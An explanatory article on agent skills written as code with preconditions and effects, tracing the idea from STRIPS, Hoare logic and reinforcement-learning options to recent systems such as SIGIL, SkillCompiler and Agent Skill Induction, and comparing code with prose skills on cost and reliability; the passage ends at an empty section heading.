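# Agent skills written as programs with preconditions and effects

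## What a skill program is and where the idea comes from

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as a robot that sorts parts or a language model that navigates a website. Much of an agent's work recurs, and a skill is a reusable procedure that it can call for recurring tasks. The agent's stored collection of skills is its skill library. Without one, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times approaches the next as if it had never seen that kind before.

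A skill program is a skill written as code, and it has four parts. The parameters are the values that a caller may vary, such as how many parts to move. The body is the code itself, including the order of steps, branches and loops, and it may call other skills. The preconditions are the conditions that must hold before the skill starts for its effects to be guaranteed. The effects, which programmers also call postconditions, are the conditions guaranteed to hold when the skill ends. Preconditions and effects together make up the skill's contract, and both consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the world such as "the gripper is empty".

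Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, define a skill in almost the same way for agents that play Minecraft, as a program with control flow, parameters, preconditions and postconditions, plus a list of the subskills it calls. Other definitions are looser, and effects are the part they are most likely to leave out. Jiang and colleagues define a skill by a condition for using it, a policy for acting, a condition for stopping and an interface through which other software can call it. Their stopping condition marks the end of a run whether or not the run succeeded, so it does not specify the skill's effects. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, do include intended effects among the six components of their definition.

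The following program, for a robot arm that moves parts from a bin to a tray, has all four parts.

```python
# The tray holds 6 parts.
def fill_tray(k):
    # requires: gripper empty; at least k parts in the bin
    # promises: k more parts in the tray than before
    for i in range(k):
        pick()    # requires: gripper empty; a part in the bin
                  # promises: gripper holds a part from the bin
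        place()   # requires: gripper holds a part; tray not full
                  # promises: gripper empty; one more part in the tray
```

Suppose the gripper and the tray are empty, the bin holds five parts, and someone calls `fill_tray(2)`. The arm picks and places two parts, one at a time. The tray now holds two more parts than before, as the contract requires. Checking for "k more" parts requires knowing how many were in the tray at the start. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action to allow this kind of check, with a precondition that tests only the input and a postcondition that tests the input and output together.

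The contract of `fill_tray` contains a deliberate fault, which a reader can find using only the lines above. It remains uncorrected for now.

### Weights, prose and code

A robot can also store the same skill in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether the network accounts for a full gripper. Changing the skill requires retraining, and Badhe and colleagues point out that the tools and conventions an agent's routines depend on change faster than the network can be retrained.

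A skill can have a contract even if its body is learned. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), robots learn from demonstrations to get from states where one predicate holds, such as `HandEmpty(robot)`, to states where another does, such as `Grasped(robot, stick)`. The `pick` in the example could likewise use a trained grasping controller and keep its readable two-line contract. Someone reading `fill_tray` would lose little, provided the contract is true of the controller, but reading the text of `pick` would no longer help anyone check that.

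Language-model agents more commonly use skills written in prose. Many load an Agent Skill package, a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and often some scripts. *Formal Skill* (2026) acknowledges an advantage of this form: people who cannot program can still describe a procedure. But the model has to interpret the description on each use, and an instruction such as "check that the gripper is empty" does not stop it from picking something up anyway. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that hand some decisions to a language model, therefore ranks a constraint that appears only in the prompt below one that code checks. *Formal Skill* proposes moving most of the procedure into code and data formats, so that the surrounding software can reject an unsafe call or prevent the agent from finishing while a required check is still open.

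Several forms of skill fall between plain prose and a full skill program. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system from the company Zep that stores each skill as a record with separate fields for preconditions, steps, completion criteria and known failures, and generates the SKILL.md text from that record. The record is structured like a contract, but the agent still receives the steps as prose. In *Skill-V* (2026), a skill may begin as a description and a procedure with no executable test. The agent can already use it for guidance, and the system proposes executable preconditions and postconditions later, once it has experience to base them on. A skill's documentation may therefore list a precondition that no code tests.

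Guo and colleagues' system, SKILL-DISCO, first writes a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour, with typed parameters, preconditions, postconditions and declared side effects. It then generates a Python program to satisfy it. One of their examples shows what code adds to a record of steps. In one household task the agent looks through two drawers, a desk and a bed before it takes a book; in another it looks through shelves and drawers before it takes a mug. The two lists of steps have little in common, but one program, with the locations and the object as parameters, describes both runs: go to a location, open it if it can be opened, look for the object, repeat until the object turns up, then take it.

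### Three older ideas

The practice of describing an action by its precondition and its changes comes from robot planning. STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a program from the Stanford Research Institute, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. It represents a situation as a set of logical formulas, where ATR(a) means that the robot is at place a and AT(B, b) means that box B is at place b. Each kind of action has an operator, which is a description with parameters. The precondition of the operator push(k, m, n) is that the robot and object k are both at m. When the planner applies the operator, it deletes the formulas on the operator's delete list, which place the robot and the object at m, and adds those on its add list, which place both at n. In the same form, `pick` has "gripper empty" and "a part in the bin" as its precondition, "gripper empty"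 on its delete list and "gripper holds a part" on its add list.

Any formula on neither list stays unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain why they chose this rule in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note on the same system. A previous planner, Green's, described actions by logical axioms and needed further axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of boxes when the robot moves. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. The STRIPS rule makes those further axioms unnecessary, but the planner's predictions can be wrong when the lists omit an effect. If the arm sometimes knocks a part out of the tray while picking and neither list includes this, the planner will still treat the part as present.

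STRIPS gave skill programs their parameters, their preconditions and the idea of an effect as a definite change to a description of the world, but its operators have no body of code. Fikes and Nilsson warn readers not to confuse an operator with the "action routine" that moves the robot. In one of their test problems, the robot had to turn on a light switch high on a wall. STRIPS produced a plan in which the robot pushes a box to the switch, climbs onto the box and turns on the light, although the institute's robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches. Every step's preconditions held, but two steps were pointless because the robot climbed onto the box and off again before pushing it.

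These plans were also linear sequences of steps. Fikes and Nilsson list loops and branches as future work and write that they would like STRIPS "to be able to generate computer programs". They also wanted it to turn its past solutions into new operators, with parameters in place of the specific boxes and places, which is close to what a skill library does now.

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare had already introduced a notation for attaching conditions to the start and end of a program. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, with Q as the program, but textbooks now write {P} S {Q}, where S is the program, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. This is called a Hoare triple, and it means that if P is true when S starts, and S terminates, then Q is true when S ends. Hoare credits the underlying treatment to Robert Floyd, who had worked it out for flowcharts.

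Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, over whole numbers from zero upwards:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q, so r is the remainder and q the quotient. With x = 17 and y = 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2 while q rises to 3, giving 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The precondition is "true", meaning the triple holds for any starting values. It holds even for y = 0, when the loop subtracts zero forever, because the triple describes only runs that end. Hoare acknowledges this limit and calls the property necessary but not sufficient for the program's correctness.

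In the modern notation, with n for the number of parts in the tray at the start, the contract of `fill_tray` becomes:

```
{gripper empty  and  parts in bin ≥ k  and  parts in tray = n}
    fill_tray(k)
{parts in tray = n + k}
```

A triple is a claim about a program and can be false. Hoare's paper gives rules for proving such claims from the program's text. Hoare also saw the conditions as useful documentation, because users can learn from them how to call a subroutine and what it accomplishes. A programmer can then replace the subroutine with any other that satisfies the same conditions, so a robot's builder can swap one `pick` for another without rereading `fill_tray`.

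Besides a guarantee of termination, a Hoare triple lacks two things an agent needs. First, it doesn't specify what happens when a run starts with the precondition false, so if someone calls `pick` while the gripper already holds a part, the contract permits any outcome. Second, Hoare's conditions cover the values of variables inside a computer and explicitly exclude input and output. A variable keeps its value until the program changes it, but a part can slip out of a gripper. A predicate about the world also needs grounding, a procedure that uses sensor readings, a web page or a database to decide whether the predicate is true.

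Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards what to do in each state, began, by contrast, with an uncertain world and no symbols. In its standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the agent chooses one elementary action at a time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added courses of action that last for several steps, called options. An option has an initiation set I, the states in which it may start; a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state; and a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. After each action, the agent observes the new state and either stops, with the probability β gives for that state, or draws another action from π. For an option that opens a door, I contains the states with a door, π has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and β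 ends the option when the door is open.

Options added reactive behaviour. An option's policy chooses each action based on the current state, so it can grasp again when a part slips, whereas `fill_tray` recovers from a slip only if someone has written the recovery into the code. But an option has no guaranteed result. Sutton and colleagues describe an option for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger. The option can start wherever the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or is in any state outside the initiation set, for instance because the robot has lost sight of the charger. They also allow options to time out, so an option may stop without having succeeded.

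To plan with options, an agent needs a separate model of their consequences. For an option that starts in state s, the model gives every possible end state s′ the weight

p(s, s′) = Σₖ γᵏ · p(s′, k)

where p(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in s′ after exactly k steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less. With γ = 0.9, an option that always reaches s′ after three steps gets the weight 0.9³, or about 0.73. The number mixes how likely an outcome is with how long it takes, which suits a planner that maximises reward. A person who wants to know whether the skill works cannot read the answer from it.

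*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) observes that much of the later work on discovering options ignored even the initiation set, the states in which an option can start, because it is hard to learn from data. But a planner needs this set to chain options together. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) cites a proof by Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez that symbols for each option's initiation set, together with those needed to compute where the option can end, are necessary and sufficient for planning with a given set of options. In the simplest case, where an option's end states do not depend on where it began, a planner can put "walk through the door" after "open the door" if every state in which the opening can end is a state in which the walking can start. This amounts to matching effects against preconditions, which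 a STRIPS operator states explicitly. A skill program keeps these statements together with the code that must conform to them.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who call a skill "transparent" or "verified" may mean any of three things. They may mean that a person can read the skill and predict what the agent will do. They may mean that the skill meets its contract, so that every run that starts with the preconditions true ends with the effects true. Or they may mean that the contract is what its users wanted.

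Whether people can read a skill program, whether it meets its contract, and whether the contract promises enough to be useful are separate questions. A learned `pick` may meet its contract on every run even though no one can read its weights, while a readable four-line program may break its contract in a case its readers didn't think of. Every program meets a contract that promises nothing, and Hoare's division routine meets its contract when y is 0 even though it never returns a quotient, because the contract covers only runs that finish.

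Hoare held that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that proof can help only if someone can state those intentions rigorously. For this reason, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* distinguishes the expected contract, which contains the constraints a piece of software needs for its job, from the implemented contract, which contains the constraints its code enforces. Software can extract much of the implemented contract from the code, but the expected contract has to come from knowledge of the job.

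Badhe and colleagues compare skills with other building blocks of agents and rate them only "partial" on whether they can be verified before use, while typed tools and fixed workflows get the top rating. Their category includes skills written in prose, for which the second question hardly has a definite meaning, so the rating is probably too low for skill programs with explicit contracts. Code has no such advantage on the third question. For example, the contract of `fill_tray` specifies only the number of parts. If the next machine on the line needs them the right way up, a tray of upside-down parts satisfies the contract but is useless.

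## Choosing what to write as code and what to leave to the model

Someone who builds a skill must decide which steps to write as code. Counting the parts in a tray suits a program, but judging from a photograph whether a part looks damaged suits a model, because the forms damage takes are hard to list in full. The model may judge the same photograph differently on another run. Many skills need both kinds of step.

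### Five forms of skill

The table below combines two comparisons of the forms a skill can take, one by Jiang and colleagues and the other by Badhe and colleagues. Static analysis means examining code without running it. A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program stopped with an error.

| Form | What people can check before a run | What a failure shows | What it costs to write |
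|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instructions | Nothing by machine; a person can read them | Only that the result was wrong | Least, with no programming |
| Script | Syntax, types and risky calls, by static analysis; results on test inputs | A stack trace, if the program stopped with an error | Programming, a safe place to run it, and repairs when an interface changes |
| Code with a contract | In addition, at least in part, whether the code meets its contract | The condition that failed and the case in which it failed | Programming, plus writing the conditions and their checks |
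| Mix of prose and code | The code and data formats, but not the prose | An error message from the code, little from the prose | Between prose and code, plus keeping the two consistent |
| Learned policy | Nothing by reading; only trial runs help | Only that the result was wrong | Demonstrations, or roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 steps of practice |

These entries come from the literature, not from a common experiment. If `place` drops a part beside the tray without raising an error, a plain script goes on to the next part. Code with a contract checks for the promised effect, "one more part in the tray", and catches the failure at that step.

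Badhe and colleagues also conclude that the forms people can check most thoroughly are the hardest to move from one agent to another. Any language model can read prose, a script needs a suitable place to run, and a formal contract may need a specialised solver. But a contract needs a solver only if its author wants an automated proof. The contract of `fill_tray` consists of comments, which work anywhere, and a programmer can turn them into tests in ordinary Python.

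The surveys differ on how many tokens a code skill uses. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Badhe and colleagues rate the number of tokens used to load code as high, while Jiang and colleagues rate it as low. Both can be right, because a model may read a whole function before using it or just call it by name.

### Agent Skill packages

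An Agent Skill is a package that combines prose and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025 and compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December.

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a package, a SKILL.md that begins with a name and a description. The text after that may take any form, and the folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup, an agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. It reads the rest of SKILL.md when it decides to use the skill, and opens the other files when a task requires them. An agent can therefore have a large skill library without filling its context, the text that the model can take into account at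 once.

The format does not require a skill to state its preconditions and effects. The description should tell the agent when to use the skill, and an optional field lists requirements such as installed software, but there is no field for effects. The official validation tool checks only the header and the naming rules, so a package with wrong instructions can pass. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), an empirical study of SKILL.md files, found step-by-step instructions in 49.2% of them and prerequisites in 31.1%. Most of these files therefore state no preconditions, even in prose.

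Anthropic recommends scripts for operations that a program does more efficiently or more reliably, such as sorting a list. Its PDF package includes a script that extracts the fields of a form, and Claude can run it without loading either the script or the document into its context. *Skillware* (2026) describes the same division in general terms, with prose covering when an exact transformation is needed and a script computing it. The model still decides whether to run the script, and it has to choose between the script and the prose if they conflict.

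### Enforcing the order of steps

*Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) proposes choosing between skills and other mechanisms by asking who decides whether each one runs and what it guarantees. A model may skip an instruction in SKILL.md, but it cannot skip a hook, a short program that the surrounding software runs at fixed points, such as before every tool call.

*Formal Skill* builds whole procedures from hooks. Its agent software, FairyClaw, keeps a small record for each running skill, with the current phase, the checks passed so far and the files still missing. The hooks read this record and decide which tools the model can see. In a skill for repairing faulty code, the usual phases are reproduce, patch, verify and report:

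- During "reproduce", the model sees only a tool for collecting evidence of the failure, so it cannot start by editing.
- During "patch", the software rejects edits to protected files and oversized changes.
- During "verify", a passing check moves the skill on to "report", and a failing one sends it back to "patch".
- During "report", the agent can finish only if verification has passed and the required files exist.

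The model still works out what the bug is and how to fix it.

*Formal Skill* compares FairyClaw with five other agent systems on 75 tasks, using a score that multiplies ratings for outcome, process and security. With GPT-5.4, FairyClaw scored 0.746 and the next two systems scored 0.744 and 0.740. It used about 47,000 tokens per task, while the other five used 80,000 to 109,000. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it came fourth, scoring 0.635 against 0.689 for the best system, but again used the fewest tokens. The token saving was large, but the scores give little evidence that FairyClaw did better work. The six systems also differ in much besides their skills, so measuring how much of the saving comes from moving the procedure into code would require running the same procedure in the same system, once as prose and once as code.

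### Compiling a prose skill into a program

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test, because its compiler translates an existing prose skill into a program. One example is a skill for complying with HIPAA, a US law on the privacy of health data. Before an agent sends such data to an outside company, it must confirm that the company has signed an agreement to protect them. SIGIL leaves recognising health data to the model because that takes judgement. Ordering the steps doesn't require judgement, so the compiled program enforces the order by making every path to the sending step go through the check.

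SIGIL sorts the operations in a skill into three kinds. If the skill supplies a script or tool for an operation, the program calls it. If an operation needs interpretation, the program prompts the model for an answer of a specified type, such as a choice between "health data" and "other". If the skill doesn't specify the steps of a subtask, such as a review by a healthcare specialist, the program passes the subtask to an agent. Ordinary branches and loops connect the operations.

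To produce the program, a model first extracts the skill's requirements, linking each to its source passage, and a second model pass looks for omissions. The model then arranges the operations into a graph. SIGIL checks the graph for errors such as missing tools or mismatched types, then uses fixed rules to turn it into code. Dantanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not prove the model understood the prose correctly.

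Their main experiment used 11 skills for regulatory compliance, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. It measured adherence, the share of applicable requirements that a run satisfied, including their order. A separate model, GPT-5, judged adherence against reference lists that experts had reviewed. When four models worked from the original SKILL.md files, their average adherence ranged from 26.2% to 54.0%. All four, including the small Llama-3.1-8B, reached 100% when they used programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled. Improving the wording of the instructions helped much less. GEPA, which rewrites instructions in response to feedback, raised GPT-4o's adherence from 32.6% to 37.2%.

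The 100% score is partly a result of the design. A program that always calls the model at a required step meets the requirement to perform it, whatever the model answers. An agent could score 100% and still mistake a patient's record for ordinary text. The results on SkillsBench are better evidence that compiling helps, because its tasks have automatic checks of the outcome. The average share of checks passed rose with all four models, by 3.5 percentage points with GLM-5.2, 20.8 with Claude Opus 5, and 34 to 36 with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o.

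On the compliance skills, three of the four models also used 21–45% fewer tokens than with the prose version, not counting compilation. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many, because it had often stopped before finishing the procedure when given the prose version.

### A test for each operation

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Away Uncertainty*, present a system called SkillCompiler that decides separately for each operation whether to turn it into code. It does so only if the operation meets five conditions:

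1. Its inputs and outputs have an explicit representation.
2. Its procedure can be clearly specified.
3. The agent can observe whether its preconditions hold.
4. The agent can verify its outputs or effects independently.
5. The available tools allow a bounded implementation, for instance one with a limit on retries.

Moving a part from the bin to the tray is suitable for code. The inputs are the positions of the bin and the tray, and the procedure is `pick` followed by `place`. A sensor can detect whether the gripper holds something, and a camera can count the parts in the bin and the tray before and after the move. The count would reveal a dropped part even if the program reported success. The arm's control software provides the movements, and the program can give up after three attempts.

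Judging whether a part looks damaged meets only some of the conditions, so SkillCompiler would leave this operation to the model. The input is a photograph, the output is "sound" or "damaged", and a program can confirm that a part is in view. But nobody has specified which marks count as damage, and a scratch that is harmless on a bracket may ruin a sealing surface. The answer also can't be verified independently, because checking it takes another judgement of the same kind.

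Redefining an operation can change whether to write it as code or leave it to the model. If "damaged" means that the diameter is off by more than 0.1 mm, and the robot has a gauge, a program can check for damage, although the check will no longer catch scratches.

A program can also call the model for the judgement and handle everything around it:

```python
pick()
verdict = ask_model(photo(), options=["sound", "damaged"])
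if verdict == "sound":
    place()
else:
    set_aside()    # promises: gripper empty; one more part in the reject box
```

If these lines replace the body of the loop in `fill_tray`, the skill's contract has to change as well. After `k` passes the tray may hold fewer than `k` additional parts, because some went into the reject box. The new contract can also guarantee only that the model judged the added parts to be sound.

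SkillCompiler tests each new program in isolation and leaves the operation to the model if it cannot produce a program that passes. Yang and colleagues compared the system with seven alternatives, including agents with no skill, a human-written skill and automatically improved prose skills. For each of six models, its average score on four question-answering and mathematics benchmarks was 6.0 to 11.9 points above the best alternative. With Kimi-K2.6, the gain was 22 points on LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 0.5 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents. Yang and colleagues suggest that tasks consisting mostly of interpretation offer less to turn into code, though the best alternative already scored 96% on DocVQA, which left little room for improvement.

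They also ran each LiveMath task three times with Gemini-3.8-Flash to see whether the results were consistent. With SkillCompiler, 11% of the tasks had both successes and failures, compared with 32% for SkillOpt, the most accurate of the alternatives. But a consistent skill isn't necessarily accurate. The human-written skill had mixed results on only 13% of tasks but solved just 28% of the problems, compared with SkillCompiler's 79%.

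Another experiment removed the component that writes the programs. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success fell from 98.3% to 53.5% and token use rose more than sevenfold. An agent with no skills succeeded on 79.6% of the tasks, so much of the fall probably happened because the rest of the system relied on the missing programs. The fall is therefore weaker evidence for code than its size suggests.

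### What code saves

Calling the model less often does not always reduce token use. On LiveMath, SkillCompiler averaged 0.45 model calls and 14,000 tokens per task, while an agent without a skill averaged about one call and 5,400 tokens.

Shortening a prose skill may not save many tokens. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared a skill of 4,550 tokens with a structured rewrite of 2,981. Agents used about 47,500 tokens per task with the original, 49,000 with the rewrite, and 47,400 with no skill. Most of the tokens went to working through the task, so code saves the most when it replaces that work.

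*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) has the most direct comparison of costs. It tested ways for agents to learn from experience in three text-based simulations: ScienceWorld, which has school science experiments; BabyAI, where the agent follows instructions on a grid; and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. One agent learned nothing between episodes, and another kept prose notes. The researchers' own system, SpeedRunner, wrote and revised a library of Python functions. Two older code-based methods, ASI and Voyager, mainly added new functions to theirs, and Voyager ran only on Crafter. Each agent used GPT-5.4-mini and practised for 200 episodes before the researchers tested it on 30 others. They repeated everything three times.

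On BabyAI, SpeedRunner raised success from about 67% to nearly 100% and cut the tokens the model wrote to about an eighth. On ScienceWorld, it matched the success of the prose notes at lower cost. On Crafter, SpeedRunner did best, although every method achieved less than 30% of the game's goals on average. It also wrote less than a third as many tokens there as the agents using prose notes or ASI.

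ASI writes skills as code but still became more expensive with practice in all three simulations, so using code was not enough to lower costs. SpeedRunner combined repeated behaviour into a few high-level functions, so the agent could often finish an episode with one or two calls. The older methods produced many narrow functions, and the model still had to choose among them.

Some of SpeedRunner's advantage over prose notes may come from how it learned rather than from the form of its skills. SpeedRunner analysed records of past episodes by running code on them, whereas the prose method had to fit the records into the model's context. On Crafter, the prose method reached the context limit, and its revisions changed nothing after that.

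### The case for prose

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other models. Agents with prose notes succeeded significantly more often than SpeedRunner in all three simulations with Gemini-3-Flash, and on ScienceWorld with Qwen-3.5-27B. SpeedRunner still used far fewer tokens. In each of these cases the model had started with a higher success rate than GPT-5.4-mini, and Huang and colleagues suspect that SpeedRunner handed too many decisions to code. On Crafter, SpeedRunner cut calls to Gemini by 94%, which left the model few chances to react when a zombie attacked.

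An unpredictable environment is not in itself a reason to choose prose over code. When the researchers varied the number of zombies with GPT-5.4-mini, prose notes helped when there were few zombies but not when there were many, while SpeedRunner outperformed the non-learning agent at every level. The strength of the model seems to matter more. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, whose performance might suffer more when code replaces their judgement. Yet the much stronger Claude Opus 5 gained 20.8 points from SIGIL's programs. SIGIL fixes the order of steps but still calls the model wherever the skill requires interpretation, so a strong model loses less than it would if those decisions were also written as code.

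Prose instructions are also more likely to keep working after changes that their author did not foresee. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a script that clicks on a travel website's `departure-input` element breaks when the site's developers rename it, but a model told to "fill in the departure field" can still find the right box. Some instructions cannot be usefully translated into code. *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026) leaves "use a persuasive narrative" to the model, and favours executable structure for commitments that must stay the same across several separately called skills.

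Finally, the people who know a job best often cannot program. Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, where the skills are SKILL.md packages, carefully prepared skills raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but 4.5 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know more about programming from their training. If so, much of a skill's value can come from specialist knowledge, which an expert can write down without code.

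*Formal Skill* suggests that such an expert could write the prose and let a model generate the code. SIGIL shows that this can work, but that someone should check the translation. Across the 11 compliance skills, GPT-5.6-Sol left out 2.5% of the mandatory requirements. Claude Opus 5 left out none, but it wrote about 16% only as instructions to the model, which the program did not enforce.

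## Getting the program from experience and testing it before use

SIGIL compiles existing prose instructions into skills. Often there are no instructions to compile, and the agent has to get its skills from experience. A language model can write code and keep what works, or extract functions from successful runs. A search can also fit a program to the behaviour of a trained neural network. All these methods need a test to decide which programs to keep, and a weak test lets faulty programs into the library.

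### Writing code and keeping what works

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented *Voyager*, an agent that plays Minecraft using GPT-4. Voyager picks a task, such as crafting a pickaxe, writes a JavaScript function for it and runs the function in the game. If the attempt fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and the state of the game and revises the code, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the function with a short description, so that it can later find the function and call it from new functions.

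Without the judging step, Voyager discovered 73% fewer distinct items. But a function needed only one success to enter the library. A crafting function may have worked only because a crafting table was nearby, and the stored code might not include that condition.

### Extracting functions from successful runs

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Skill Induction (ASI) for agents that use websites through elementary actions such as clicking and typing. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, and ASI learns only from the runs that the model accepts.

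In one example, the agent has to count the reviews in a shop's administration pages that mention the word "satisfied". ASI turns the run into skills as follows:

1. It cleans the record by deleting steps that caused errors and shortening the agent's reasoning to one sentence per step, which cuts the reasoning from about 88 tokens per step to 13.
2. The model proposes functions, here one that opens the list of reviews and one that searches it.
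3. The model rewrites the old run so that it calls these functions wherever possible.
4. ASI deletes any elementary actions after the last function call.
5. It executes the shortened run on the website, and the agent has to finish the task from there.

```
Original run                 Rewritten run
click('Marketing')           open_marketing_reviews()
click('All Reviews')
fill(757, 'satisfied')       search_reviews(..., 'satisfied')
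click('Search')
send_msg_to_user('2')        (deleted before the re-run)
```

The original run ended by sending the user the correct answer, "2", and step 4 deletes that message. Otherwise, the re-run would give the correct answer even if both functions were broken.

New functions enter the library if the re-run meets three conditions. The model must judge that it solved the task, it must have called at least one new function, and every call to a skill must have changed the state of the website. The last condition is a crude check of effects, because a function that opens the wrong page also changes something. ASI doesn't check preconditions. It prompts the model to document each function's arguments, return value and examples of use, but not the situations in which the function works. For example, `search_reviews` needs a page with a search box for reviews, and the agent has to work that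 out.

Wang and colleagues tested ASI on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. All the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ASI completed 40.4% of the tasks, compared with 36.3% for Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores its skills as text, and 32.7% for an agent that learned nothing. The paper reports relative gains of 11.3% over AWM and 23.5% over the agent without learning, which are differences of 4.1 and 7.7 percentage points. ASI also needed fewer steps, 5.0 per task compared with 5.9 for AWM and 5.6 for the agent without learning.

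The gap was wider on longer tasks. To change both a billing and a shipping address, ASI took 4 steps and AWM took 27, while the agent without skills reached its 50-step limit before finishing. Some skills also worked on websites where the agent had not learned them. `search_product`, learned on the practice shop, worked on the website of the retailer Target. A sorting skill did not, because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target's sorting options open in a sidebar.

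Testing the skills seems to have contributed more to ASI's success rate than making them callable. On the shopping tasks, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of storing what the agent had learned:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untested text, for reference | 32.6% |
| Tested programs, for reference | 36.4% |
| The tested programs rewritten as text, for reference | 39.0% |
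| Tested programs that the agent could call | 40.1% |

Text made from tested programs accounted for 6.4 of the 7.5 points of improvement. Some of that may come from the programs' structure, because the untested text often mixed separate jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list. The test was also selective. ASI added skills 15.6% of the time, while AWM, which doesn't run its workflows before adding them, added workflows 31.4% of the time.

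A function taken from one successful run can still be too rigid. In *Lifting Traces to Logic*, Shao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave ASI a few demonstrations from ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and from WebShop, a simulated online shop. With GPT-4o, ASI completed 70.6% of the household tasks and 7.5% of the purchases. ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with actions and stores no skills, completed 85.8% and 20.0%. ASI did better than ReAct on TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting system, by 77.8% to 62.0%.

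Shao and colleagues blame the lack of conditions in ASI's functions. For example, a recorded run may open a fridge and take out an apple. A function that repeats those two actions fails in a kitchen where the apple is somewhere else, because it never checks whether the fridge contains one.

Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction (NSI) adds condition checks to a draft program by comparing it with recorded runs. At each recorded state, NSI works out what the program would do next. If that differs from the demonstration, a language model looks for a predicate that separates the two cases. For example, if the agent opens the fridge in one run but finds it already open in another, the program gains the branch "if the fridge is closed, open it". NSI then merges the programs from different runs, keeping a merged version only if it reproduces the demonstrations from more starting states than before. It also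 favours shorter programs.

After this stage, NSI completed 93.5% of the household tasks, 30.5% of the purchases and 78.5% of the crafting tasks. Once it could also repair its skills after failures during use, the figures rose to 98.0%, 44.5% and 95.2%.

NSI compares the program with recorded runs, which suits tasks that can't be restarted from exactly the same state. This is a weaker test than a re-run because, when the program chooses an action the demonstrator did not take, the record doesn't show what would have happened next.

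### Fitting a program to a neural network

Before language models could write useful code, researchers often had to search for programs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wanted a readable program that could drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Searching directly for the program with the highest reward worked poorly, because small changes to a program can change its reward erratically. So they first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that imitated it.

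A person supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that limits the form the program can take. The sketch for driving allowed if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard formula that corrects an error based on its current size, its recent sum and how fast it is changing. The search had to find the conditions for the branches and the numbers in the formulas.

To compare a program e with the network N, the algorithm adds up the differences between their outputs:

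d(N, e) = Σₕ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

Each h is a history of sensor readings from a set of examples. In every round, the algorithm tries programs with a structure similar to the current one and keeps the one that imitates the network most closely. But an unfinished program may steer towards a wall, where the network never goes, so the network's laps contain no example of what to do there. The algorithm therefore has the current program drive, records the situations that arise, and adds them to the examples with the network's response to each. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

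Rewritten in Python, the program that it found for the accelerator is short:

```python
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
error = target - rpm
acceleration = (3.97 * error
                + 0.01 * sum_of_last_five_errors
                + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

The car aims for a slightly higher engine speed when it is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors. The rule is easy to read, but you can't tell from the code why 48.79 is the right number.

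Verma and colleagues report that their programs could complete a lap but did not perform as well as the neural network. However, the programs drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred more easily to new tracks. The method needs a simulator, a network that already performs well and a person who knows roughly what a good program looks like. The search also favors programs that imitate the network, so a program that matches it closely can reproduce its mistakes.

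### Whether models write useful skills

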